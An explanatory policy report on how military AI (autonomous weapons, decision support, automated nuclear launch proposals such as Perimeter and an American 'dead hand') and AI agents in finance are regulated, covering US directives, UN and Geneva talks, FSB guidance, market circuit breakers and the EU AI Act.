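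The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs of staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of purchasing for the second. They examine, among other things, whether the weapon would work as intended against a realistic enemy and whether operators could use it lawfully. Some supervised defensive systems, such as those protecting ships from incoming missiles, are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

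These procedures bind the Pentagon's own staff but give outsiders no rights, and the Pentagon can change them without a vote in Congress. The central phrase has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association. A practical reason to keep it flexible is that a crew defending a ship from a dozen missiles cannot examine each target the way an officer planning an air strike can. But this flexibility leaves outsiders with no fixed standard for telling whether the judgement in a particular case was adequate.

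Pentagon officials said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. An update could clarify what judgement requires, but it could also loosen the reviews, so members of Congress who want to keep the reviews have a reason to put them into law first. The directive also leaves out most decision-support systems, because a program that recommends targets is not itself a weapon, even if an officer follows nearly every recommendation.

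### What the Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would turn much of this policy into law. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it.

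The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic a system used to select targets. These records would make it easier to answer questions like Gillibrand's about the strike on the Iranian girls' school. Without them, investigators would have to rely on the memories of the people involved, who might not know that software had shaped the information they received.

The committee would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful where disasters are rare, because they can expose a fault before it kills anyone. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their tactics in response. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds this year, even though these checks would give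 it much more work.

The draft's ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons would go further than the posture review, but it would not cover targeting or warning. On conventional weapons, the committee largely supports the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous systems and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's members evidently see the controls as a way to field more AI safely.

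There are no reports that the draft has become law. Negotiators also have to consider the House committee's proposal to extend Directive 3000.09. That proposal could matter more for decision support than anything in the Senate text, because it would bring the software that makes recommendations under the directive.

### Voluntary rules for military AI

Outside nuclear weapons, the broadest international commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it. They agree to conduct legal reviews, test systems throughout their working lives, and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. They also agree to train staff to recognise the limits of AI, partly to reduce automation bias, and to build systems so that people can switch off any that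 behave unexpectedly.

The declaration applies to decision support as well as to weapons, which makes it unusually relevant to tools such as Project Maven. But it is voluntary, and each government judges its own compliance. The original 2023 draft also had a clause calling for states to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the current version has no nuclear clause. Kimball reports that diplomatic work on the declaration's principles has stalled under the second Trump administration.

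The United Nations has opened a separate discussion of military AI. In 2024 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report, which focuses on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold further talks. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. American diplomats warned of a "global governance regime" that would place a critical technology under central control, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

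The resolution only encouraged cooperation and authorised three days of talks. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that governments and outside groups held these talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject. Kimball calls them inconclusive. They remain one of the few forums where nearly all states can discuss AI that recommends targets or plans, since the older Geneva negotiations concern weapons that act by themselves.

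### Geneva's choice of "elaborate"

Those older talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol could also restrict autonomous weapons, and it would bind the states that accepted it. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

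An expert group spent three years preparing possible contents for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted them unanimously on 4 September 2026. Its chair described the result to a preparatory meeting that month, according to a transcript on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* page. The group agreed on how to describe these weapons, confirmed that the law of war applies to them, and called for human judgement and control to ensure that armed forces obey that law. It also agreed on measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability, and on the principle that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

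The description determines which systems any future rules would cover. An earlier draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers to a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A system must perform all three functions to meet this description. If software identifies a target and an officer selects it, the system falls outside that draft, even when the officer has only seconds to consider the choice. A treaty that used this language would not cover Maven and Gospel, leaving them to other rules.

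States also disagree about what human control requires. Russia and Austria could both accept the words "human judgement and control" while expecting very different things from an operator. Russia told the September meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war, but that each state should choose what form that control takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria argued that different national interpretations could undermine the law, and complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

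At the review conference in November, the chair proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States instead proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments can update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would leave countries with different obligations depending on whether they had ratified it.

The second point applies to almost every arms treaty, but a treaty can still influence countries that stay out. Banner and Backbone cites the United States, which never joined the 1997 landmine ban but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. That is only one case, and the treaty's influence is not stable, since Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently moved to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

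The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. Some governments had rejected "negotiate", which would have implied work towards a treaty. The expert group will now develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the decision a "significant achievement" and stresses that a binding agreement remains possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, noting that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

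Both reactions are reasonable. The members have a deadline and an agreed starting text, which they lacked for most of the previous decade. But a state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can oppose it again in 2028, and the mandate restricts no weapons in the meantime.

### Which uses the rules cover

Nuclear launch is the subject of the most pledges, and autonomous weapons have the most detailed procedures. Nuclear warning and decision support have the fewest specific rules, even though armed forces have the most immediate uses for AI there.

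| Use of AI | Main rules and pledges | Legal force | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | Pledges by seven nuclear states; UN resolution 80/23 | Not binding; the Senate draft would create a US ban | How much time and information the person must have |
| Carrying out a nuclear order | US fiscal 2025 defence act; US, British and French pledges; resolution 80/23 | The act is law but only states a policy; the rest is not binding | Which steps need a human action |
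| Nuclear warning and assessment | US, British and French pledges on "informing" decisions; resolution 80/23 | Not binding | Whether software may filter or interpret data before a person sees it |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | Law of war; Directive 3000.09; Political Declaration; Geneva talks | The law of war binds states and the directive binds the Pentagon; the declaration is voluntary and the talks have produced no binding rules | What counts as enough human judgement, and which weapons to ban |
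| Decision support in conventional war | Law of war; Political Declaration | The law of war binds states but has no specific rules for AI; the declaration is voluntary | How thoroughly a person must check a recommendation, and whether staff must record AI's role |

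## The case for adopting military AI faster

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made the case for rapid adoption on 9 January 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, whose title uses the current leadership's name for the Pentagon. He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, but which can also mean agreement between departments in administrative writing.

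Advocates give four main reasons for adopting military AI faster: it could give leaders more time by sorting information sooner, compensate for human mistakes under stress, keep a rival from gaining an advantage, and spare civilians by making weapons more precise. Each reason supports different uses, and few advocates want software to launch nuclear weapons.

### Sorting information sooner

Armed forces collect far more information than their analysts can read. In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later ones of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Nobody connected the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst, points out in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that American commanders had meanwhile been planning to bomb and invade the island. He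 thinks software that connected such evidence almost instantly would make crises safer. The backlog has persisted, and by 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5% of the data its sensors collected.

This is good evidence for software that searches, links and ranks intelligence, which could save weeks or months, but in nuclear warning the possible saving is minutes. Strategic Command promised in 2025 to speed up human decisions, without saying whether a president would have longer to decide or would decide sooner. In a statement that Hays quotes, General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, added that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

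### Decisions under stress

In War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, write that a president warned of a nuclear attack would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and choose, perhaps on the way to a bunker or an aircraft. The president would never have practised this, because presidents do not take part in the military's regular exercises. No president has been in this situation, so their argument relies on how people generally behave under stress, not on a record of presidential mistakes.

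Lowther and McGiffin propose that each new president work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and record a preferred response to each. In a real attack, software would show the president the option closest to that earlier choice. Much of the benefit would probably come from the rehearsal, which needs no AI.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants AI to help predict how an enemy will react, which is another human weakness. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he imagines planners asking a model about a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast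 as one input among several. Peters would never let AI choose targets or courses of action, but he would let it rank nuclear strike options during a war by how likely each was to end the fighting, which comes close to the "adaptive" targeting that Kimball opposes.

Peters concludes that if models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. He gives no evidence that they can, and such evidence would be hard to get. In his example, the total chance of a nuclear response is 12%. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 150 comparable crises to tell a 12% risk from a 6% risk. Developers could test a model on conventional conflicts or war games, but success there might not carry over to nuclear crises.

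The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mainly data that confirmed their existing fears. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz report in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that this bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

### A race to learn

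Hegseth's main argument is that military AI is a competitive race in which "speed wins". He wants to speed up learning in particular. Units would try new software in the field, report problems within days and install updates faster than an enemy could adapt. An army that started late might discover the same problems in the middle of a war. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has also complained that the department historically used too little AI.

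The strategy sets up seven projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial models. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though some plans are in a classified annex.

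Hegseth's evidence is mostly an analogy with American AI companies, where small competing teams improve their products quickly. The analogy is reasonable for office software and test-range experiments, but weaker for combat, where the first sign of a fault may be a strike on the wrong people.

Fast learning also depends on noticing mistakes, and parts of the strategy could make that harder. Hegseth tells officials to remove obstacles in several areas, including testing and certification. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. That might include the weapon reviews in Directive 3000.09, although he does not mention the directive. He also wants suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, so a model could be replaced just as operators were learning its weaknesses.

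Moving first carries another risk. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) expects responsible use to be hardest early on, when people have little expertise. AI in nuclear command might be destabilising at first, and less so as people understood it better. If so, the first country to deploy it would do so when it was most dangerous.

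The competitive argument is strongest for conventional uses that armies can practise repeatedly, such as drone operations and planning. They can't practise nuclear war this way, as Lowther and McGiffin (2019) acknowledge in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. To deter an attack, a nuclear state also has to be able to retaliate after one, but it doesn't have to be faster than its rival at everything.

### Precision and civilian deaths

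The American example of a missile that recognises a school bus and abandons its attack illustrates the humanitarian case for adopting military AI faster. Better recognition might also let an army use a smaller warhead or wait until a street is empty. These benefits would justify using AI to check targets, estimate the danger to people nearby or call off strikes, but not to strike faster.

Hegseth does not use this argument. He wants AI to make American forces "more lethal and efficient". He orders officials to measure how fast they deploy it, how much people use it and how it affects the mission, but he does not ask them to count civilian deaths.

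An army could become more precise and still kill more civilians. If software halved the deaths per strike but led commanders to order three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half. A precise weapon will also hit the wrong building if the intelligence is wrong. To show that the software reduces civilian deaths, supporters would have to compare deaths in similar operations with and without it, and count the extra strikes it made possible.

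### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

Most advocates of military AI oppose automated nuclear retaliation. Peters does, and Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, but in a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, they also insist that a person be involved in targeting and use. The main exceptions are Lowther and McGiffin, who take their idea and its name from the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand".

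Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains how the system was meant to deal with this. On a warning of attack, the leaders could send a preliminary command that opened the channels for a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to give one, but did not itself launch anything. The reserve post could give the order only after confirming nuclear explosions and establishing that both the leadership and the military's central command post were lost. Special command missiles would then carry the order directly to the silos.

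Accounts differ on whether anyone at the reserve post had to make a decision. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the system automated and treats a false signal within it as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and never operated. These documents are the best evidence available, though Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and does not show how much freedom the officers had. A Russian missile commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed, according to *Russia's Dead Hand Soviet-Built Nuclear Doomsday Device*, but it is unclear how the system works today.

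Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain Soviet leaders. In a Wired interview quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich and another Soviet source said that leaders who were sure of retaliation would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so the system could not deter the United States. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

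Lowther and McGiffin base their case on shrinking warning times, which could fall to six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile. In 2019 they presented four possible responses: an AI-based system, forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on clear signs of an attack, and weapons that would leave an adversary with equally little warning. About five years later they argued that the United States needed a dead hand more than ever.

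Their proposed system has two modes. In manual mode, it offers the president his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it detects incoming weapons, finds the closest attack in the president's prepared list and authorises the matching response. The president would switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so.

This would be riskier than Perimeter in one important way, because the American system could retaliate against missiles still in flight, or against a false alarm, whereas Perimeter required nuclear explosions to have happened. Lowther and McGiffin would guard against error by having several different algorithms assess the data and calling in a person if they disagreed. That helps only if the algorithms make different mistakes. If they all relied on the same faulty satellite data, they could wrongly detect an attack. Engineers call it a common cause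 failure when one fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

O'Brien replies that the United States doesn't need such a system, because it always has missile submarines at sea. He also thinks Lowther and McGiffin exaggerate the new threats. A hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a traditional ballistic missile over long distances, so it gives leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from near the American coast have been a danger for decades.

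Submarines protect the weapons, but someone still has to order their use if the president is dead. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, or a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions for a submarine's captain to open if the government has been destroyed. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in some circumstances. An officer with that authority might use it without good reason, but can also doubt an alarm for reasons that no programmer foresaw.

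### Threats that nobody can call off

A state might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. A nuclear-armed country may suspect that a threat against it is a bluff, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer removes some of that doubt. Scholars compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window.

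In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, he keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, Western intelligence confirms that Russia has turned on an AI system that will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. Members of the public read one version, chosen at random, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

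The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, whether Britain should join in crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use one by mistake. The table shows how answers differed between the automated threat and the human-controlled one.

| Sample | Expected nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking anyway | Expected risk of accidental use |
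|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

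People in the second public sample read a milder text, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. This may be why the text's effect on support was less clear.

The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy but the least certain. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people. The MPs also became more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

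An explicit threat also put more pressure on the MPs than automation did. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat under Putin's control reduced MPs' support for attacking by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat reduced it by another 0.18. A real leader would also have to convince the other side that the system existed and was switched on, which the experimenters told participants to assume.

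Still, the findings give an aggressive government a reason to automate. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that although Perimeter was for defence, a similar system could protect an invasion by deterring the victim's allies. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, however, argues that political leaders would never let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet decision not to use an automatic mode supports that view, though a leader whose ordinary threats were failing might be more tempted to automate.

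The same findings strengthen the case for a ban. If automation gave one state an advantage, its rival would have a reason to automate too. Once both had done so, neither would have an advantage and both would face a greater risk of accidental war. Better testing would not solve this, because a more reliable launch system would make a state's threat to launch more credible, and states would be more tempted to automate.

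A ban on automated threats might also be easier to enforce than most limits on military AI. A state gains nothing from such a threat unless it tells its target, so it could not benefit from breaking the ban in secret. But a government already willing to invade a neighbour might ignore the ban, and inspectors could struggle to tell a working system from a bluff.

### Who gets the saved minutes?

The more modest claim, that AI gives leaders more time, depends on what the adversary does. Suppose a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. Detecting and assessing it takes five minutes and sending out the response takes three, which leaves the president seven to decide. If AI halves the time those other steps take, he has 11. But if the adversary then deploys a missile that arrives in ten minutes, he has six, which is less than the original seven.

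Lowther and McGiffin accept much of this. They wrote in 2019 that AI might ease the problem only "to a small degree", because a president with at most six minutes would still have too little time. One of their alternatives was to place missiles near the adversary's borders to shorten its warning time, in the hope of forcing it to negotiate. If both sides did this, each would take away the time the other had saved by using AI.

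In conventional war, commanders may not try to use the time AI saves for thinking. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to treat cycle time, the time it takes to complete a round of work, as a "decisive" variable. Under that policy, a staff that finishes its analysis an hour early will probably be expected to act an hour early. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* similarly claims that new nuclear systems in all nine nuclear states are built to shorten the time between detection and decision. Too little is public about most of those states to confirm this.

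The argument that AI saves time is strongest when an opponent does not set the deadline, as with the photographs of the Aleksandrovsk. It can also apply to nuclear warning if a state's forces can survive an attack, because its leaders can then use the extra minutes to check the evidence instead of launching sooner. According to Podvig, Soviet planners relied on such forces and expected to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions before retaliating. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an American strike, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

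## The arguments and rules on limiting AI in finance

The debate over AI in finance is about how strict the controls should be and who should set them. Hardly anyone proposes banning AI from banks or markets. Some regulators and outside advisers want, or are at least considering, hard limits such as human approval for transactions above a set size, a kill switch that could halt faulty AI across a whole market, and direct supervision of the companies that supply the main AI models. Banks and their trade associations answer that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, that AI improves fraud detection and pricing, and that strict rules would push business towards less regulated firms.

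Many of them set out their positions in the summer of 2026, when the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked for comments on its draft guidance for financial firms.

### The case for hard limits

The most far-reaching idea came from Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor, who asked in a June 2026 speech whether markets need a control that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She left the question open. She asked it because regulators have mostly checked whether each firm uses its models well, but no single firm can see or stop many firms' agents reacting in the same way.

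Others want firms to set an agent's limits before they switch it on. In its draft, the FSB preferred performance thresholds set in advance, but conceded that these might be harder to set for AI agents. MSP Advisory, a small advisory firm, replied that this concession gave up the principle where autonomy makes it indispensable. It pointed out that trading desks don't get a wider limit when they can't state their limits in advance. It also said the draft was not binding enough at four points.

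Ramasamy, who responded as an individual, proposed that software enforce a boundary around each agent. The agent could act freely inside it but would need a person's approval to go beyond it. Ramasamy also warned that several low-risk programs can together carry out a high-risk action. For example, one program might read invoices, a second match them to suppliers and a third send the money. A bank that assessed the first two separately might see no danger in either.

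The third demand is that financial firms make sure their critical technology suppliers can withstand disruption. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, told firms this when he wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026. He also asked governments to support the safe release of advanced models (FSB, 2026).

### The industry's case

The banks' most practical objection is that people cannot check everything an agent does. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards one goal, and Breeden herself doubts that a person could approve them all. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers, two associations of banks operating in the United States, argue in their comment letter *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI can sometimes oversee agents more accurately than people can. A person usually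 reviews a sample of an agent's work, while software can review all of it almost immediately. The associations give no figures for the improvement.

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global trade association, makes a similar point in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It found that 81% of the firms it surveyed used AI to help govern their AI models in the first half of 2026. This shows that the practice is common among those firms, but does not measure how well it works. The IIF also fears that a rule requiring human oversight everywhere would keep staff busy with checks that catch few problems.

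The best evidence that AI benefits finance comes from fraud detection. One large international bank built an agent that proposes new rules for spotting fraud, working on top of a system that monitors more than 80 million payment and online banking signals a day. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. But The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that the bank's analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The industry's best example therefore has a human in the loop. A before-and-after comparison at one bank also cannot separate the agent's effect from other changes that year.

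The evidence on pricing is weaker. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) summarises case studies that the FSB collected from firms. An insurer cut the time for a quick quote from one to three business days to about 45 seconds. A midsize bank cut the time to draft a credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, although its software extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy. Neither case shows that the firm judged risk better. A large bank postponed a machine-learning model for trading after finding that it did not consistently beat the older model. That example still supports the industry's position, because ordinary testing caught the problem.

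The IIF argues that rules which slow banks' adoption of AI give an advantage to criminals, who can use it without compliance checks. The FSB accepts part of this argument. Its final report lists weaker defences against cyberattacks among the risks of not adopting AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

The two American associations add that strict rules for banks alone would shift activity to firms without equivalent rules. This worry is reasonable because a borrower refused by a bank can often go to another kind of lender, but the associations give no example of AI work that has moved for this reason. They propose applying comparable standards to comparable risks inside and outside banking. That would remove the incentive to move, and regulators could do it either by extending strict rules to other firms or by relaxing the rules for banks.

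Banks want regulators to do more about AI suppliers. The Global Financial Markets Association argues in its response (GFMA, 2026) that dependence on a few AI companies is a risk to the whole system, and that individual firms lack the bargaining power to manage it. The IIF reports that more than half of the firms in its survey cannot test outside models as thoroughly as their own. Banks have an interest in passing responsibility to someone else, but the limit they describe on what they can check is real.

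The two sides are closer than they first appear. JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes controls that many advocates of hard limits would recognise. Some actions would be off limits to an AI agent, others would need approval from one or two people, and staff could halt an agent or revoke its access. The bank also suggests studying approval patterns to find people who are rubber-stamping. But it wants each firm to choose its controls based on its own risk assessment, and a firm that does so will naturally give more weight to its own losses than to those its agent might cause elsewhere.

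### Checks before a trade and halts after it

Share trading already has hard limits that apply whether a person or a program places the order. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator, adopted its market access rule for brokers that send orders to exchanges. The broker's systems must reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they repeat earlier orders. The broker must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

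The regulator requires every broker to set limits at a suitable level but lets the broker choose the numbers. The rule also partly addresses the worry that business will move elsewhere, because a lightly regulated fund that trades through a broker faces the same checks. It does not guarantee safety, since it was already in force when a faulty program nearly ruined the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

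A circuit breaker acts later in the process, halting trading automatically when prices move too far. If the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes. They stop it for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Exchanges halted the whole market this way four times in March 2020.

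A separate rule, introduced after the crash of May 2010, covers individual shares. It blocks trades outside a band around the share's recent average price, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Both kinds of halt work without anyone knowing what caused the fall, but neither would stop an agent that was steadily losing its own firm's money without moving prices much.

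The European Union also regulates how firms build and run trading algorithms, under a markets law called MiFID II. A firm must test an algorithm away from live markets, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release and any substantial update. Once the algorithm is running, the firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill switch ("kill functionality" in the rules) that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange. Every year, the firm must test its systems with twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months.

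These rules cover programs that decide details such as an order's price, size or timing with little or no human involvement. They would apply to a language model that traded by itself, but not to one that only advised a trader who then entered the order. Similarly, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover most decision-support systems.

AI agents also make the testing requirement harder to meet. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once is weaker evidence that it will pass again. A firm also cannot retest after an update it doesn't know about, and the IIF reports that suppliers increasingly add AI functions to existing products without telling clients beforehand.

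### Models and the companies that supply them

American bank supervisors have long published guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or that its staff misuse one. The usual safeguard is validation, where people who did not build the model check its design, data and results. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The new version still describes how banks should develop, use and test models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers.

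This weakens the argument that existing rules cover every technology. An American bank now has more specific guidance for a traditional credit-scoring model than for an AI agent that can move money, although its general duty to operate safely still applies to the agent. The exclusion has a good reason, since the Bank Policy Institute had argued in 2025 that traditional validation was poorly suited to generative AI. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for comments on how banks use these systems.

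The EU has a broader law on technology failures, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage and test their computer systems, report major incidents, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. These rules apply whether the supplier sells AI, cloud storage or ordinary software.

Under the same act, European authorities can designate a technology company as critical and supervise it directly. They can demand information, inspect the company and recommend changes. The company can refuse a recommendation but must explain why. National regulators can ultimately require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

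The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then require the company to test its services and report incidents to them. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies. The GFMA says the British regime could help firms get information from suppliers. In the United States, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers want regulators to use the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine certain companies that work for banks, to get more openness from suppliers.

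Direct supervision of AI suppliers would address one of the harder practical problems in the banks' letters, which is how to replace an AI service that fails. The FSB's draft suggested that a firm might switch to another provider or do the work by hand. The IIF considers manual work unrealistic where agents handle large volumes, because no firm keeps enough spare staff. The American associations add that a replacement model may behave differently and bring new risks. An exit plan can therefore meet the legal requirement and still not work when it is needed. A supervisor who can inspect the supplier has some chance of preventing the failure.

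### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act treats AI in finance as high-risk in only two cases, when a lender uses it to judge a person's creditworthiness and when an insurer uses it to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The credit category excludes fraud detection, and the Act does not list trading as high-risk. The Act is mainly meant to protect people from unfair decisions, not to stop a market crash.

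The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have good data, records of what they do and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to stop it and to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU institutions moved to postpone them until December 2027. The European Central Bank wants to exclude simple statistical methods such as linear regression from the high-risk category, because people can already see how they work.

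A separate part of the act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build the models into their own products. This may help with the banks' complaint that they know too little about what they buy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. But the act doesn't give financial regulators a way to turn off an AI model in a falling market.

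### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The FSB's draft, published on 10 June 2026, offers 12 "sound practices". Four concern how a firm's leaders govern AI, six cover its use from design to retirement, and two deal with cyber risks and suppliers. The FSB (2026) says the practices are not meant to set an international standard or impose a prescriptive approach, and its consultation page (FSB, 2026) calls them a "menu".

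The draft was firmest on agents that handle money. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, firms should consider requiring one or two people to approve transactions above certain thresholds, restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, and recording each transaction. For other work by agents, the FSB leaned towards "human-in-command", in which people set the boundaries and watch overall performance instead of approving each decision. It also expected firms to need AI that monitors other AI and alerts staff when an agent drifts.

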